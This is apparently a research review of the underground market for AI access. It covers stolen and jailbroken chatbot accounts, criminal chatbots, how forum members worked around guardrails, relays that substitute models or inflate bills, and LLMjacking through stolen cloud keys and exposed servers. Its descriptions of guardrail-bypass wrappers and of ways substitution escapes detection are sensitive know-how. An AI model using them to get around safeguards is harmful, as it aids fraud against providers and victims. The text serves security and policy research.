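The forums did have a lively trade in accounts on mainstream chatbots. Members who kept hitting usage limits looked for cheap premium accounts. Others wanted help getting around bans, as earlier members had with social media bans. The security company Halcyon found the same preference in early 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that most of the offers Halcyon saw were for stolen and jailbroken AI services. A jailbroken service is one that someone has manipulated or altered to bypass its guardrails.

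Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an automated service, advertised on Exploit, that buys Claude logins in bulk. It offers more for expensive subscriptions and for those with most of their usage allowance left, and the advertiser is willing to use a guarantor. This is some of the better evidence that the trade is real, because a bulk buyer presumably expects to resell the logins, while a seller can advertise logins that don't exist.

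Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of cybercrime. They found nobody selling AI services for the tedious work of setting up servers, maintaining botnets, spreading infections or cashing out, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built into it. They argue that if such tools worked, guides and add-ons for them would have appeared on the forums, as happened with earlier kinds of crime.

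In 2026, Trellix found an advert for something closer to an agent, a tool that would take the address of a company's website and return a complete plan for a ransomware attack. Buyers showed interest within a day. Trellix could not verify that the tool works as advertised, and even the seller claims only that it writes the plan, which the customer must then carry out. The advert for a possibly related product calls it "a tool, not a wizard" and warns that serious work takes skill with AI.

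The main users of AI in the Cambridge archive were people running low-level frauds and get-rich-quick schemes. They filled websites with generated text to collect advertising revenue, sold generated e-books, and used chatbots to talk to more romance-scam victims at once. Some schemes made a few hundred dollars a week, and most still took hours of copying, pasting and editing. But Google's AI summaries also drew visitors away from their websites, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

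### What changed in 2026

Forum members began using Claude in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it mainly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and much less for code specific to cybercrime. A sample that favours talk about programming would exaggerate this growth, but a separate keyword search also showed that threads mentioning Claude increased rapidly early in the year.

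Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the new AI tools, and complaints about badly built AI projects became much more common. Many members announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices and less freelance work. Producing software faster is no advantage when everybody can do it, and Hughes and colleagues describe AI help with coding as a new baseline.

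Members also began requesting and advertising AI "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Some wanted to hire people with AI expertise instead. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes more offers since January 2026 to employ or work with people who can put AI to use. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a member who wanted an AI call centre built and received many offers of help. Members also discussed agents more often, mostly for routine maintenance and running fake accounts. The market is more developed than it was in 2025, but it is still far from offering a packaged product that could replace a criminal gang.

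Scams also increased, generally involving fake resale of Claude access or fake upgrades to its "max" plan. Scammers advertise what people want to buy, so these fake offers are decent evidence of demand but not of supply. A researcher who counts adverts without testing them will include the fakes.

### Guardrails as friction

Although Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry, they conclude that guardrails appear to work. Early on, forum members found ways around them fairly easily. After late 2024, they complained that such methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. A crypter's disguise lasts about as long, so a business built on these methods would need the same constant upkeep.

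Many members turned to open-weight models instead. A jailbreak for one of these keeps working because the developer can't change a copy someone has already downloaded. But members found these models slower and much less useful, and running them takes a lot of hardware. Guardrails left these members with worse tools but didn't stop them. Worse tools still matter because profits in this trade often depend on doing something cheaply thousands of times.

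ReliaQuest saw the same shift in 2026, with forum members increasingly willing to give up some capability for a model they could control and rely on. Others wanted accounts from the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that relax some restrictions for vetted security teams. One seller raised the price of such accounts from $140 to $600, citing high demand, and another member claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify these claims.

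| What the forum post offers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ChatGPT account | From $0.10 | Muncaster |
| Claude login, as priced by a bulk buyer | $0.50 to $35 | Trellix |
| Chatbot using the WormGPT name | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| AI assistant for hacking and card fraud | $100 a month | Trellix |
| Account from a programme for vetted defenders | $140 to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| AI system built to order | $1,500 to more than $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

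These are advertised prices, and the goods differ in more than their guardrails, since a vetted account is also less likely to be closed than a stolen one. Still, few people would pay hundreds of dollars for a vetted account if a ten-cent one did everything they wanted.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work. Their example is a service that charged $1 a picture in 2023 for fake nudes of real women. If a mainstream model made these pictures for anyone who asked, people would have little reason to pay the service.

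The evidence for friction is limited because it consists largely of complaints. A member with a reliable way around the guardrails has good reason not to mention it, since publicity would help the developer block it. The benefit of friction also depends on open-weight models remaining clearly worse than the frontier models that guardrails protect.

### What a count of adverts measures

Security companies describe a much busier market. Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. The posts came from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Cynthia Kaiser, who runs Halcyon's ransomware research, presented the figures at a trade conference in June.

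A count like this measures how often people post, not how many products exist, how many people buy them or whether they work. Ten sellers who each posted once a day in five places would produce 1,400 posts in February. By Kaiser's own account of the trade, sellers automate sales through Telegram bots and advertise the same product in a channel, on a forum and on a website so that one outlet survives if another closes. Because the starting figure is only 38, a few sellers who post often could account for much of the rise.

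Copied announcements and relabelled old goods inflate simple counts of new AI products. In April 2026 the administrator of one forum announced a tool for disguising malware and claimed to have refined it with Claude. Sophos found that somebody else had posted an almost identical announcement on X the day before. Sophos also examined an advert for an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a well-known hacking tool, with a connection to Claude added.

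The security company Flashpoint (2026) reported that "AI-related illicit discussions" rose from 362,000 in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December, an increase of about 1,500%. Halcyon found just 38 posts that same December. The two companies watched different places and counted different things, but if both were tracking the growth of one market, it is strange that one recorded a surge in a month when the other found so few posts.

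Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 million a month, well below the December peak. The report mentions "high-density spamming" in the channels where sellers advertise, and its sources include ordinary public sites such as Reddit and GitHub. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives Flashpoint's total for 2025 as more than 1.5 billion. That total must measure something different, since twelve months at the December peak would come to about 72 million.

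Such figures also change meaning as people repeat them. The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, describes Flashpoint's finding as a 1,500% surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime", although Flashpoint had counted discussions rather than crimes.

An earlier count conflicts with the Cambridge study more directly. The security company KELA found that mentions of malicious AI tools rose by 200% in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025), but Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of such tools decline from early that year. KELA also monitors Telegram, so some of the discussion may have moved there. Repeated adverts could also have raised the number of mentions while buyers' interest fell.

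The companies sell security services, so they have more reason to publicise a sharp rise than a flat trend. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware. Flashpoint sells intelligence from underground forums, and recommends in its report that organisations get such intelligence. Group-IB (2026), which also sells threat intelligence, calls weaponised AI "the next revolution in criminal tradecraft". Their numbers could still be right, and these companies can see into channels that academics can't.

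Security vendors' analysts are often more careful than the vendors' headlines. Rapid7 describes a volatile market exposed to hype, in which many of the smaller brands are "scam-of-the-month" services. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) calls criminal adoption "widespread but uneven" in the same months as the jump in adverts that Halcyon reported. Hughes and colleagues also saw more AI services on offer in 2026, so Halcyon is probably right that the number of adverts rose, but the size of that rise is weak evidence of how much the trade grew.

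The Cambridge pool shows the risk of relying on volume. It took in about 2,600 threads a month up to December 2025 and about 11,000 a month afterwards. Wider collection may explain part of the increase. Whatever the cause, the researchers who read the posts found a change in programming habits but no fourfold change in what criminals could do.

### AI talk on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues examine how much of the discussion on a single large forum concerns AI. The forum, Dread, is an English-language dark-web site laid out like Reddit. They collected all 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions.

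Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, or 0.30% of the total. That is an undercount, because the list contained names such as ChatGPT and Claude but not the word "AI" by itself. The Cambridge search, by contrast, matched too many posts. Matches still rose from fewer than two a month to nearly 30 after ChatGPT came out.

Comparisons within the forum are more useful, since the same list applied everywhere. The hacking community produced 62% of the matches but less than a fifth of all content. The community that discusses attacking banks produced three matches in eight years, and the one for money laundering produced five, the first 27 months after ChatGPT's release. This agrees with the Cambridge finding that nobody was selling AI for cashing out. ChatGPT came up 375 times, and WormGPT and four similar products came up 109 times in total.

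Comment counts give a rough idea of how members received posts about AI. In the hacking community, these posts drew no more comments than others, but in the communities that deal in stolen card data they drew a median of eight, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret the extra comments as a response to novelty, because AI was still an unusual subject in the card-data communities.

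Dread is a discussion forum that doesn't host sales, and the researchers left out the communities that marketplaces use for customer support. Their data are therefore better evidence of interest in AI than of its supply. Data collection also ended in the month when Hughes and colleagues saw mass adoption of Claude begin. Activity was concentrated, with 8.8% of the accounts writing 48.4% of the content.

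### Who is missing

The Cambridge study covers only forums that anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only forums, private groups and gangs that never advertise, where the most capable criminals are likely to be. Hughes and colleagues accept that some people may have found effective uses for AI and kept them quiet, but argue that useful methods normally spread and that a major change elsewhere would by now have left some trace on open forums.

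That is a good argument about cheap methods that many people can use. It is weaker for a well-organised gang with an agent that reliably finds victims. Such a gang would have a strong reason to hide the agent from competitors, so the open forums would look much the same whether or not the gang existed.

Forums may also be quiet because, according to Flashpoint, criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and have less need to ask for help or buy a service in public. If so, discussion could shrink while use grows, as may have happened with AI-written articles. Flashpoint also says that criminals are developing their own malicious models. This seems to conflict with what Ciancaglini and Sancho found a few months earlier, unless Flashpoint mainly means altered versions of open-weight models.

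Forum data are most useful for studying the mass market, where ordinary members say what they want, what they paid and what disappointed them. Evidence about the most capable groups has to come from investigations of their attacks. The Cambridge data also end in July 2026, so they don't cover anything criminals have adopted since.

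## What buyers receive, and whether escrow can protect them

Adverts only show what sellers promise, so researchers have to buy the services and test them to find out what customers get. Several groups have done this, but the recent tests covered relays that mostly serve ordinary customers and did not cover sellers on criminal forums.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of criminal AI products, using data from 2023. Of the 212 products it counted, only 14 were commercial services advertised on underground markets. The other 198 were chatbots that anyone could use on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites for building and sharing chatbots.

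The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, seven by paying and two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but received nothing. BlackhatGPT was the most expensive of the 14, at $199 a month. Another seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal. Yet two of WormGPT's payment addresses took in about $28,000 in under two months, and money was still arriving in September 2023, after the service had closed. A seller's revenue is poor evidence that customers received anything.

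The products that the researchers could examine ran on eight models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two open-weight models. Of the 198 public chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The hosting websites named the model behind each chatbot, and source code revealed the model behind some of the commercial services. For three services whose models were harder to identify, the researchers collected about 15,000 answers from six likely models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart by their writing and code. The classifier was right about 87% of the time in tests, and its results for the three services agreed with other evidence, such as their network traffic.

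They then gave each service the same requests for malicious code and checked how much of the output would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program. The table covers the seven commercial services whose model they identified.

| Service | Price | Underlying model | Answers with code that compiled | Still working in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | No |
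| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% | No |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open-weight) | 21% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Yes |

Buyers could not judge quality by price or by the underlying model. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, but their results were very different. Much of the difference probably came from the instructions each seller added to get past the model's guardrails.

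Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system, and none of the 22 that compiled worked against it. The phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a survey with 83 usable responses, people recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before such chatbots existed. These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what a criminal could get from AI today.

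On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired the two Davinci models, and DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working. Anyone who had paid $150 for WolfGPT was left with a program that called a retired model. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts in the study were still up, although more than half of the services the researchers had tested no longer worked.

### Paying for a free model

FreedomGPT survived because its model was open-weight, and nobody could retire the copies. But its customers could have downloaded the same model for free. Some of the same researchers later searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for "uncensored" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*). They started with about 1,200 known examples and found 11,598 uncensored models by tracing which models people had built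 from which others, and from what training data. In their tests, a random sample of 84 answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for a set of ordinary models.

People had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each, but downloads don't measure crime. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was the most popular, with almost 20 million downloads. Its French developer released this general-purpose model without safety training, and many people build on it for ordinary reasons. The researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Most were about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

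Some experienced forum members gave newcomers free instructions and scripts for building a cheap substitute for products that others sold, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. This limits what sellers can charge for a wrapper on an open-weight model, since customers pay mainly to avoid setting one up themselves. Access to a frontier model is worth more because there is no free copy, but customers depend on the seller to supply the advertised model.

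### Which model is answering?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German information security centre CISPA, tested whether relays do so. The researchers started with papers from two large AI conferences and searched the published code for web addresses used in place of an AI developer's own. They found 17 relays, used in 187 academic papers. Many of the customers were in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. These relays are grey-market businesses, but a forum seller with a pool of accounts has the same opportunities to cheat, and a criminal customer has even less recourse.

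The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular relays between September and December 2025. Their main check was a fingerprinting test, in which they sent each relay a fixed set of questions, turned the answers into a list of numbers, and looked for the closest match among models they had already measured. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the advertised model matched only loosely. When the researchers tried the method on honest and dishonest services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest one 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time.

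The researchers used a separate statistical test to check whether a relay's answers could have come from the same distribution as the official model's, and found a difference in most comparisons. The test missed almost a fifth of the substitutions in their own trial, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly, while the three relays that claimed to sell the same model averaged about 37%. On a legal benchmark, the relays scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's service. Yet all three relays' fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but switched off or reduced the reasoning it does before answering, to save money, though nobody has confirmed this. The three relays' scores were also nearly identical,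 which might mean that they shared a supplier or that something in the test affected all three in the same way.

The GPT-5 results have the opposite problem. On two relays, the fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of these relays charged OpenAI's full price. But the relays scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest, and a model that small should have done far worse. Either the relays sent only some requests to it or the fingerprint was wrong. Buyers who want to detect a substituted model therefore need to check both the model's identity and the quality of its work.

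Substitution also affects customers who want help with crime. When the researchers tried several known ways around guardrails, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through the relays than through Google. So a method that works on the official model might fail on a relay.

A more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that sold one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it could answer but cheaper models tended to get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed noticeably from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst relay got 41% of the Opus questions right, while the official service got them all right.

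Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality, but they had only 24 cases from three relays. The gap in the newer study suggests a link, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A low price is probably a warning sign, but buyers who pay more may still get poor quality.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model they could retest, seven switched between passing and failing. Some of these were borderline cases, but one relay that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored 25 points below it in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, this relay returned some correct answers and others saying the prize hadn't been awarded yet. A customer would see the same mix if the relay had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

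### What the bill measures

Developers charge for AI by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, checked the bills of ten commercial gateways, which resell many developers' models through one account. They calculated what each customer should pay as:

(input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

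Cached tokens are input that the system has recently processed and may bill at a discount. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what the formula predicted. One overcharged by 7.6%, and the other charged $11.09 for work that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices, an excess of 62.8%. One gateway that billed accurately still charged $10.14 for a workload that cost $2.27 from OpenAI.

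The formula can't detect a reseller that inflates the number of tokens. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official services, and five relays reported at least 4,200 extra input tokens. For one question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to the request or made the number up. At the six relays where the researchers could check, the amount deducted from their balance matched the reported use to the cent. One of these six was among the five with inflated counts, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens.

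Output is no easier to check, because the providers of many models charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three proposed systems for auditing such charges and found that, in the most permissive setting, a dishonest provider could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection. All three systems relied on evidence from the provider. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how a provider could raise the bill even with an accurate count, by making the model write longer answers.

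Resellers can also save money by dropping the earlier messages in a long conversation. Lin, Wan and colleagues held 25-turn conversations in which they gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. GPT-4o passed every check when accessed directly from OpenAI. Through one gateway, it passed only one of five attempts at the 24th turn, perhaps because the gateway had dropped earlier messages or switched models. A customer who asks single questions might never notice this, but an agent working on a task for hours would lose track of what it was doing.

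### Why escrow fits AI access badly

Escrow works well for a database of stolen passwords because the buyer can check all of it on delivery. But most AI access is provided over weeks, so a seller can supply the real model while the buyer is checking it, collect the money, and switch to a cheaper one the next day.

The guarantor could instead hold the money for the whole month. But then the seller has to pay for the model in advance and trust the buyer, who can't return the answers already received and might use the service until the last day and then complain. Releasing the money weekly would split the risk but give the guarantor more work, and most AI access is too cheap to justify that.

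Even a diligent guarantor would struggle to judge a dispute. If a developer closes an account halfway through the month, the seller can blame the buyer's requests, and the buyer can say that the account was stolen and its owner noticed. Only the developer knows the reason. In Wu and colleagues' study, one relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds, although they had sent only harmless questions. The researchers don't know why. Customers who ask for help with crimes would presumably get more refusals, and a seller who wants to protect a pool of accounts has good reason to drop them. To contest being dropped, a customer might have to show the guarantor those requests.

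The seller may already have that record. A relay has to decrypt each request before passing it on, so its operator can read everything the customer sends and change what comes back. A criminal's requests could include stolen files, passwords to a victim's network and plans for the next attack, which the operator could use, sell or give to the police. Wu and colleagues looked for malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless coding requests and confirmed none. But their test couldn't detect whether a relay stores conversations, because storage leaves no trace in the answers. Escrow can at best return the buyer's money, and the seller could still use what it has read.

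### How cheats drive out honest sellers

Herley and Florêncio argued that doubt about quality crippled the trade in stolen cards, because honest sellers could not convincingly prove that their cards were good and buyers had no effective guarantees. The trade in AI access has much the same weaknesses.

In an invented example, real access to a frontier model costs a seller $60 a month to supply and is worth $100 to a customer. A cheap substitute costs $10 to supply and is worth $20. Customers can't tell which they are getting, so they will pay no more than the average value, which is $68 if six sellers in ten are honest. An honest seller then makes at most $8, while a cheat who supplies the substitute makes up to $58. The higher profit attracts more cheats. Once fewer than half of the sellers are honest, customers will pay less than $60 and the honest sellers lose money on every sale. When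 they leave, only the substitute remains, and it sells for no more than $20.

Cheats can copy most kinds of proof that an honest seller could offer of its quality. Herley and Florêncio mention a fraudster who posted a screenshot of a hacked bank account with more than $21,000 in it, but anybody could have faked the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues report that some AI resellers now display "model verification passed" badges next to their prices, and they call such claims unverifiable. A seller can also sell the same stolen account many times, a problem Herley and Florêncio noticed with bank logins. The buyer of a bank login can't safely change the password, because the bank would alert the owner. Several buyers of one AI subscription would use up each other's allowance.

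The market hasn't collapsed as completely as the example suggests. In the first round of Wu and colleagues' test, 11 of the 20 relays showed no clear difference from the official service, though the test could miss partial substitution. These relays sell openly and rely on repeat customers, so they have a reason to deal honestly. Herley and Florêncio expected criminals to solve the problem similarly, by returning to partners who had delivered before. If established groups buy AI access this way, the worst products will go to the least experienced buyers, and a researcher who buys from public adverts will underestimate what those groups can get.

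### What might work better

A free trial lets buyers try the product before paying. XXXGPT's seller offered a demonstration on Poe, where a careful customer could have discovered how rarely its code compiled. Trials work best for wrappers, because a few dozen messages cost the seller little and show whether the chatbot will answer forbidden questions at all. They are poorly suited to agents, since one realistic task may use a lot of computing and many forum members want free access without ever paying. A trial also gives buyers no evidence of what the seller will supply next month.

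Short subscriptions limit how much a buyer can lose, and they can make honest trade more profitable than taking the first payment and disappearing. Suppose a seller charges $25 a week, of which $5 is profit, and has a 90% chance each week of keeping both the customer and its source of access. An honest seller can expect to make $50 from that customer ($5 ÷ 0.1), while one who disappears makes $25. If the seller instead charges $100 a month in advance, of which $20 is profit, the chance of lasting another month is only about 66%. Honest trade is then worth about $58, and disappearing is worth $100. Weekly or prepaid terms therefore favour relays and wrappers, which can charge by the message, as DarkGPT did. But short terms encourage honesty only if supply is fairly stable. If the weekly chance of survival falls to 75%, honest trade is worth $20, and even the weekly seller makes more by disappearing.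 Developers who close resellers' accounts more quickly may therefore make the remaining sellers less honest as well as less reliable.

Replacement guarantees are meant to protect buyers from account bans. Google has reported that some sellers guarantee continued access, and a seller with hundreds of accounts can replace one more cheaply than a customer can. This favours large relays and bulk account dealers over individuals with a few stolen logins. The guarantee fails when many customers claim at once, which could happen if a developer found a way to recognise a relay's accounts and closed all of them in a day. It also ends if the seller shuts down, and four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified have already closed.

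Buyers could test the model themselves. *KBF* (2026) describes a method of questioning a model about obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. The questions are harmless, so a criminal could collect the genuine model's pattern from an ordinary account. A forum could also run the test for its members.

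Dishonest sellers can make substitution harder to detect by replacing the model for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes relays that do this from those that replace the model entirely. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, answered a quarter of the requests, and 78% of the time when it answered half. A relay might also recognise the test questions and send those to the real model. Testing works best for API keys and relays, where the advert names a model and software can repeat the questions cheaply. It helps less with a wrapper or a managed agent, whose seller may never have promised a particular model.

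A buyer who pays by result no longer needs to know which model did the work. A seller who uses an agent to find a way into a company's network can sell the working access, and the guarantor can hold the money until the buyer has logged in. The seller then bears the risk of bans, bad models and inflated bills, and can manage it better than the buyer could. The buyer also doesn't have to show a stranger every request. Payment by result therefore favours managed agents, but only for tasks with a result that both sides can check the same day, which rules out most long-running frauds.

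Escrow works better for what an agent produces than for access to the agent. A seller of that output looks like an ordinary access broker or malware developer and doesn't need to mention AI in the advert.

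## Where resold access to frontier models comes from

Resellers of frontier model access need a steady supply of working accounts or keys, and somebody has to pay for what their customers use. Some resellers steal credentials or hijack servers that companies have left open. Others open accounts in bulk or split one paid account among many customers. Evidence about this supply comes from victims' bills, decoy servers, batches of stolen data and conversations with people in the trade, each of which covers part of it.

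### Stolen credentials

LLMjacking, the use of stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models, has been a resale business from the beginning. The cloud security company Sysdig described attackers doing this in May 2024 and, according to CyberInsider, coined the name. CyberTalk's *LLM cyber threats loom large* explained that the attackers meant to sell the access to other criminals while the owner of the cloud account paid.

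At first, attackers used models that the victim had already switched on. Sysdig later found them switching on models themselves, and recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's AI service on 11 July 2024. It estimated that an attack using the most expensive models could cost the victim over $100,000 a day. According to Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), Sysdig's history of the subject, attackers also began to pool several stolen accounts behind one server, which hid the credentials from its users. This let them sell stolen access as a relay, and by early 2025 Microsoft was suing a group it calls Storm-2139 over this kind of trade.

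Victims have since been billed the sums that Sysdig estimated. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the victim had never activated the AI services on its bill. A company with a cloud account can therefore lose money this way even if it doesn't use AI.

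The credentials leak in ordinary ways. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) lists the routes that Google described, including keys that programmers left in public code, badly configured cloud accounts, and a fake portal that tricked AI users into handing over their login tokens. Once inside, the attackers looked for more credentials and created their own accounts to keep their access.

Google has begun to see a division of labour between people who break into networks and people who sell stolen AI access. It calls the sellers' relay services "LLM Mixers". Their operators don't need to know how to break into networks, which fits the economic prediction that AI access would become a specialist business.

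One such relay offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, the operator would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in $1 million, so its revenue was probably far smaller than the victim's loss. The operator could offer unlimited use for a flat fee because heavy use cost it nothing until the victim noticed.

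The victim may notice too late, and a company that checks its cloud bill once a month has little chance of limiting the damage. Google saw one attacker make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Request counts are a poor guide to cost, however, because a request can contain anything from a single word to a whole program.

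### Logins from infected computers

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, keys and session tokens (which keep a user logged in) from an infected computer. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs and give some away to attract subscribers.

Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examines one free batch of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta, which sells login and identity services, searched the batch for tokens belonging to AI providers and counted those that had not expired on the day of release. The table gives some of the results.

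| Provider | Different login tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if Google's tokens count, and Google uses the same login for email, documents and its other services. Microsoft's and Amazon's figures have the same problem. Anthropic's are easier to interpret because the company sells little besides AI. Its tokens were on about 7% of the machines, and fewer than a third of those tokens were still valid.

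OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different kind of token. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens in a separate search and attributes most of them to OpenAI. Across these and a related type of token, 1,843 had not expired.

Working API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. But a single key can be worth a great deal, because a company's key may lack the usage limit of a personal subscription and let a thief keep spending until somebody sets a cap or cancels the key. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

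Some of the tokens counted may no longer work, because the owner has logged out or an employer has spotted the theft and reset the account. Free samples are also likely to be older than the logs that customers pay for. Even so, such a large supply helps explain why a stolen ChatGPT account can cost ten cents, and why a bulk buyer of Claude logins on Exploit could be selective about usage allowances.

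### Hijacked servers

Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines, and others put a chatbot on their website that passes visitors' questions to a frontier model. If either kind of company forgets to require a password or limit use, strangers can run their own requests through the model.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) investigated who exploits such mistakes. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their decoy imitated badly protected AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026.

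One reported supply chain begins with bots scanning the internet for exposed servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines test the servers to find out which models they offer and how good the answers are. A marketplace at the end of the chain sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

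The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, as Cohen and Fogel make clear, though people often attribute them all to this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between it and the marketplace.

Part of the evidence linking the tests to the marketplace is that the machine that tested the decoy had an internet address in the same small block as the marketplace, at a Dutch host with thousands of abuse complaints. This suggests a connection, but a host that ignores complaints will attract many unrelated criminals. The timing is also ambiguous, because anyone who reads public scanning results could reach the decoy a few hours after a scan.

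The evidence about who runs the marketplace is better. The greeting on its administration page included the alias "Hecker", and it shared technical settings with another service that people had publicly accused of attacking its competitors. But this doesn't establish where the marketplace gets the access it sells. Cohen and Fogel describe no case in which a paying customer's request arrived at their decoy, which would have settled the matter. They identify the operator only by aliases and publish no reply from that person to the charge.

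Another reason to doubt that exposed servers supply the whole marketplace is that companies' own servers mostly run open-weight models, so hijacking one doesn't give access to Claude or GPT. If the marketplace really sells models from 30 providers, it would also need exposed chatbots, stolen keys or its own accounts. Morin treats the marketplace as confirmation that LLMjacking has become commercial, but her details come from Pillar, so both accounts rest on one investigation. Google's later cases are stronger evidence of commercial resale.

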